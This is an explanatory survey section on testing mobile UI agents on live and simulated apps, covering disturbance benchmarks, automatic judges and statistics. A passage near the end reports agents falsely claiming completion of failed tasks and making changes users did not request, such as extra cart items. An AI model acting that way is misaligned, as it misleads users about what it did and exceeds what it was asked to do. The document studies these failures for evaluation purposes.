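*Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for agents trained on live iPhone apps, with a language model judging each step as well as the final result. An agent can therefore get credit for closing an advertisement even if it later fails the task. When moved to Android, the agents did nearly seven times as well as one trained only by supervised fine-tuning. The absolute gain depends on the starting success rate, however, since a rise from 2% to 14% would also be sevenfold.

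## How should reliability be tested on real apps?

Testing an agent on a live food delivery app exposes it to real advertisements and slow pages, but no two runs are the same. A test that repeats exactly leaves out much of what makes the app difficult.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | Repeats exactly? | Shows recovery? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded screenshots | Yes | No | A wrong tap has no consequences, and a valid alternative route counts as an error |
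| Emulator with inserted disturbances | Nearly | Yes | The apps are usually simple and quiet |
| Simulated copies of commercial apps | Nearly | Yes | The copies leave out advertisements, live feeds and slow connections |
| Live commercial apps | No | Yes | Content and app versions change, agents need accounts, and runs are hard to score |

Recorded screenshots are good for quick checks, such as whether a model can find a close button. Emulator tests such as AndroidReality, by Liu and colleagues, and AnTrap, by Gan and colleagues, make it easier to tell what caused a drop in performance. But screens in AndroidWorld, another emulator benchmark, have only about 20 interactive elements on average, according to *MobileExplorer*, and commercial apps are often much more crowded.

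Simulated copies of apps make tests easier to repeat, but they can leave out the disturbances found in live apps. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 557 tasks in copies of 17 popular apps, including Amazon, Uber Eats and WeChat, and every run starts with the same data. The best of 19 agents, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.3% of the tasks, even though the copies have no advertisements, live recommendations, network delays or loading failures. A low score on a live app is therefore weak evidence of poor robustness, because the task may be just as hard without disturbances.

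*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides 28 simulated apps that run in a web browser and store the phone's entire state as structured data. A tester could copy the simulated phone mid-task and continue once with a pop-up and once without it. There is some evidence that results carry over to physical phones, where a model trained in MobileGym kept 95% of its improvement in a test limited to 59 selected tasks.

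With live apps, a tester can't set the starting data or look inside the company's servers to check whether an order went through. MobileBench-OL and AndroidDaily handle these problems differently.

### MobileBench-OL

*MobileBench-OL*, which researchers at Xiaomi published in January 2026, has 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps on physical phones with real accounts. It includes 310 tasks in two versions, one clean and one disturbed. In the disturbed version, each step has a 20% chance of one of these problems:

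- **Repeated action:** the harness carries out the agent's action twice.
- **Dropped action:** the harness doesn't carry it out at all.
- **Delay:** the agent sees a prepared loading page. If it acts instead of waiting, its action lands on the real page behind.
- **Pop-up:** the agent has to close a prepared pop-up.

The table shows success rates in percent for four of the 12 agents. Each kind of problem affected a different group of 76 to 79 tasks.

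| Agent | Clean | Disturbed | Repeated action | Dropped action | Delay | Pop-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 61.0 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 41.6 |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 46.5 | 37.4 | 49.4 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 15.6 |
| M3A | 40.6 | 16.5 | 22.8 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 37.2 | 25.0 | 28.6 |

Pop-ups seem to have done the most harm. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored about as well with the other three problems as on clean runs, but nearly 20 points lower with pop-ups. The groups contain different tasks, so harder tasks in the pop-up group could explain some of that gap. At least one agent had more trouble with another problem than with pop-ups. All 12 agents date from 2025 or earlier.

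The drops probably understate the effect of a disturbance. A person needs an average of 5.6 steps for these tasks, and with a 20% chance of a disturbance at each step, about three in ten runs of that length would have none.

Live apps also keep the changes an agent makes. After each round of testing, another agent resets the phones by following detailed instructions for the reverse task, such as emptying the shopping cart or turning off a large-text mode. People judged about 241 of 255 resets successful. The roughly 14 failed resets could make later tasks easier or harder.

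Some actions can't be reversed, such as marking all messages as read. For a daily sign-in, the test accepts either a tap on "Sign In" or a label showing that the account has already signed in that day. An agent could therefore get credit for a sign-in that an earlier agent completed.

The researchers repeated the tests on newer versions of the apps two months later, and scores changed by no more than 5%. A tester comparing two agents should still use the same app versions for both.

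### AndroidDaily

*AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) tested agents on 350 tasks in 94 closed-source apps, again on physical phones. The agents faced whatever pop-ups and slow pages the apps produced, with no disturbances inserted. Each agent had one attempt per task, with a limit of 60 steps and 40 minutes.

Each task has a written guideline that covers what the agent must do, how good any text or other output must be, and what the agent must not do. For example, if the user only wants to preview an order, making the final payment counts as a failure.

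An automatic judge called GRADE then reviews the run. It goes through the screenshots step by step and collects evidence, such as a price that appeared on only one page. It then compares the evidence with the guideline to determine whether the agent succeeded and where any failure began.

Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 62.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 58.6%. UI-TARS-1.5, the best of the models trained specifically to operate interfaces, reached 42.3%. Sui and colleagues concluded from the logs that the leading general models were better at recovering from pop-ups and wrong pages, while the specialised ones often continued along the wrong path or got stuck in loops.

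The stronger models were often too slow. In one run, an agent chose a cinema from a list, but an AI-generated answer appeared and pushed the list down before the tap arrived, so the agent opened the wrong item. This stale action happened in a live phone app, a setting most timing experiments leave out, but a single example can't show how often it happens.

Scores on AndroidDaily rose quickly. In July 2026, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) showed Alibaba's agent, which had trained on more than 100 physical phones, scoring 97.5%. The agent also completed 92.2% of the more than 400 tasks in Alibaba's own benchmark, which uses more than 100 live apps, compared with 86.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

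Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of a benchmark. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier version of AndroidDaily, with 235 complete tasks and a separate test of 3,146 recorded actions.

### Do the automatic judges agree with people?

MobileBench-OL uses fixed rules to judge runs. For example, when the task is to change to a random profile picture, the agent must tap "Avatar" or "Change Avatar" and then "Shuffle", but it can take any route to get there. The table compares these rules with GRADE.

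| | MobileBench-OL's rules | GRADE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs that people checked | 1,080 | 879 |
| Agreement with people | 97.5% | 87.4% |
| Successful runs, according to people | 556 | 213 |
| Failed runs judged successful | 5 | 86 |
| Successful runs judged failed | 22 | 25 |

The rules rarely accept a failed run. But all the runs in this check came from UI-TARS-1.5, and the researchers had refined the rules using sample runs from that agent, so agreement could be lower for other agents. Wu and colleagues also criticise the rules because an unexpected pop-up or a small app update can break them.

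GRADE agreed with people on 87.4% of runs, but labelling every run a failure would have given 75.8% agreement, because most runs had failed. Almost a third of the 274 runs that GRADE labelled successful had failed. Its labels would give a success rate of 31.2%, compared with the 24.2% that people found.

People also find such runs hard to judge. On 100 visually ambiguous runs, five non-experts agreed with the expert verdict 49 to 60% of the time without the guidelines and 56 to 67% with them, while GRADE agreed with it 72 to 73% of the time. When GRADE used GPT-4o instead of Gemini 3 Pro, its agreement on the 879 runs fell to 65.6%.

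These errors also affect high scores. GRADE accepted 188 of the 213 successful runs, or 88%. At that rate, a perfect agent would score about 88%, so the 97.5% for Alibaba's agent must come from a different judging method or from runs that were easier to judge. The improvement since May is much too large for judging errors to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

If a pop-up makes a run harder to judge, the judge's mistakes will change the measured drop in robustness. A tester should therefore have people check a sample of each agent's clean runs and a separate sample of its disturbed runs.

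### A procedure for paired tests

1. Run each task with and without the disturbance, using the same app version, account, starting data and limits. On a live app, do the two runs close together and alternate which comes first, since prices and recommendations change.
2. Check that a person can complete the disturbed task, and allow enough extra steps and time for recovery. If the right response is to hand control to the user, as with a CAPTCHA, count that as a success.
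3. Vary when the disturbance appears. A banner that loads before the screenshot tests whether the agent can handle a new layout. One that loads while the model is thinking tests for stale actions. Set some delays in seconds from the opening of the page, so that a faster agent benefits from its speed.
4. Repeat both the clean and the disturbed runs several times, and log whether the disturbance actually appeared.
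5. Use more than one account, because agents may do worse on screens with personal content, as Park and colleagues found.
6. Decide in advance which failures to exclude. A broken phone says nothing about the agent, but a slow connection may be part of the test.

For the last step, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* uses a model to review each run and separate the agent's mistakes from failures of the phone, app or network. This is useful for training, but in a robustness test it could hide the problems the tester wants to study. A reasonable rule is to exclude a run only if a person could not have completed it either.

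### What should a tester record besides success?

The number of extra steps shows what a disturbance costs when the agent still succeeds. It is also useful to record how the agent gets back on course, for example with the recovery score that Zhang and colleagues used for GPT-5.6 Sol and other models:

$$RA = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the agent left a workable route. For the $i$-th departure, $c_i$ is $1/L$ if the agent returned after $L$ steps and 0 if it never returned. An agent that strayed three times, returning after one step, returning after four steps and then never returning, would score (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 0.42. A tester should report this score alongside $N$.

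Tests should count false claims of completion separately from other failures. In MobileBench-OL, Mobile-Agent-V2 claimed completion in every failed run on the 310 paired tasks. The share of runs with a false claim rose from 53.5% without disturbances to 62.6% with them. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, it rose only from 17.4% to 19.4%. A false claim can do more harm than an admitted failure because the user may not find out until later, such as when a food order doesn't arrive. *VLAA-GUI* (2026) names false completion as the main remaining failure of its desktop agent.

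An agent can also complete the task and do something else that the user didn't want. MobileGym checks for this by comparing the phone's complete state before and after each run. The nine agents that Wu and colleagues tested made unexpected changes in 4.7 to 14.5% of runs, and the rate differed by a factor of nearly two between agents with similar success rates. Screenshots may not show such changes, and a screenshot-based judge that Wu and colleagues checked was wrong in 10.2% of cases.

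On a live app, a tester can't compare the app's complete state. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate review of each run for actions nobody requested, such as adding an extra item to a cart, because a tester can't list every possible mistake in advance. It also makes sense to check the cart, order history, sent messages, subscriptions and permissions after each run.

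Failed runs also need to be checked for lasting changes to files or records. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test on desktop programs, sorts runs into four outcomes instead of two because an agent can fail and still leave such changes.

### How many tasks are enough?

As an illustration, suppose an agent solves 50% of 116 tasks, the number in AndroidWorld. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary by chance, is

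$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{116}} \approx 0.046$$

or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 59%. AndroidDaily's 350 tasks reduce the standard error to about 2.6 points at a score of 62%, so Gemini 3 Flash's lead of 3.4 points over Gemini 3 Pro could easily be due to chance.

Running the same tasks with and without pop-ups makes a real drop easier to detect. Suppose the agent solves 58 tasks on clean runs and 46 with pop-ups, a drop of 10.3 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the drop would be 6.5 points, and the result could be chance. If they came from the same tasks, and the agent failed 20 that it had solved on clean runs but solved 8 that it had failed, the standard error would be 4.5 points, because differences in difficulty between tasks would no longer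 add noise to the comparison.

McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose result changed. With $b$ tasks lost and $c$ gained, it calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(20-8)^2}{28} \approx 5.1$$

If the pop-ups had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The losses and gains in D-GARA give a value of 7.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which indicates a clear drop, and 3.0 for GPT-4o, which does not.

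### Once in three tries, or every time?

For a second illustration, suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chances over three attempts are

$$\text{at least once: } 1 - 0.3^3 \approx 97\% \qquad \text{every time: } 0.7^3 \approx 34\%$$

The first figure, the kind AnTrap reports, is useful to a developer who wants to know whether the agent can do the task at all. The second is closer to what matters to a user who has the agent order dinner three nights in a row.

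The same calculation doesn't work for a benchmark's average score, because an agent may solve some tasks almost every time and others never. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured this on OSWorld's desktop tasks. The table's last column shows what the middle column would be if every task were equally hard. All figures are percentages.

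| Model | Average success | Solved in all three runs | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 19.1 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 13.1 |

The models were more consistent than the simple calculation suggests, but still far from reliable. In ten runs, the GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time. Roughly four in ten tasks were therefore solved on some runs but not others, even though nothing was deliberately changed between runs.

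Small differences between runs can have large effects. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) describes two runs of a desktop task that matched for four steps, diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite scores. Even after a clean reset, the clock, notifications and web content may differ, and each new screenshot affects the agent's next decision.

Turning off the randomness in a model's output doesn't remove the need for repeated runs. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when they made cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of the three runs. Testers who repeat runs only on an identical set-up may therefore overestimate how consistent an agent will be on people's own devices.

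Repeated runs on physical phones take a long time. At AndroidDaily's limit of 40 minutes per task, one pass through the benchmark could take up to 233 hours per agent, and three clean and three disturbed passes could take up to 1,400 hours. Sui and colleagues ran each task once for this reason, and suggest repeating a representative subset. A tester could also do most of the repeated runs in simulated apps and use the phones for a smaller set of paired tasks.

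### How do interruptions add up?

An agent that recovers from most interruptions can still fail often on a long task. Let $S_0$ be its success rate on clean runs, $n$ the number of steps, $q$ the chance of an interruption at each step and $r$ the chance of recovering from one. If interruptions are independent and any failed recovery ruins the task, the success rate is

$$S = S_0\,\bigl(1 - q(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

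As a third example, suppose an agent succeeds 75% of the time without interruptions, and its task has 20 steps with a 10% chance of an interruption at each. A run then has two interruptions on average.

| Chance of recovery | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| 90% | 0.75 × 0.99²⁰ | 61% |
| 70% | 0.75 × 0.97²⁰ | 41% |

If each run had only one interruption, as in AnTrap, the same agent would succeed 67.5% or 52.5% of the time. Such a test can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it would be in an app full of ads.

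Real interruptions are probably not independent. An app may show three pop-ups when it opens and none afterwards, and an agent that can't find one small close button may not find the next. If the same few apps cause most of the failed recoveries, the agent will do better overall than the formula predicts but fail almost every time in those apps. Recovery also takes extra steps, during which more interruptions can appear. To see these patterns, a tester needs to record the app, pop-up type and result for every interruption, as well as the result of the whole task.
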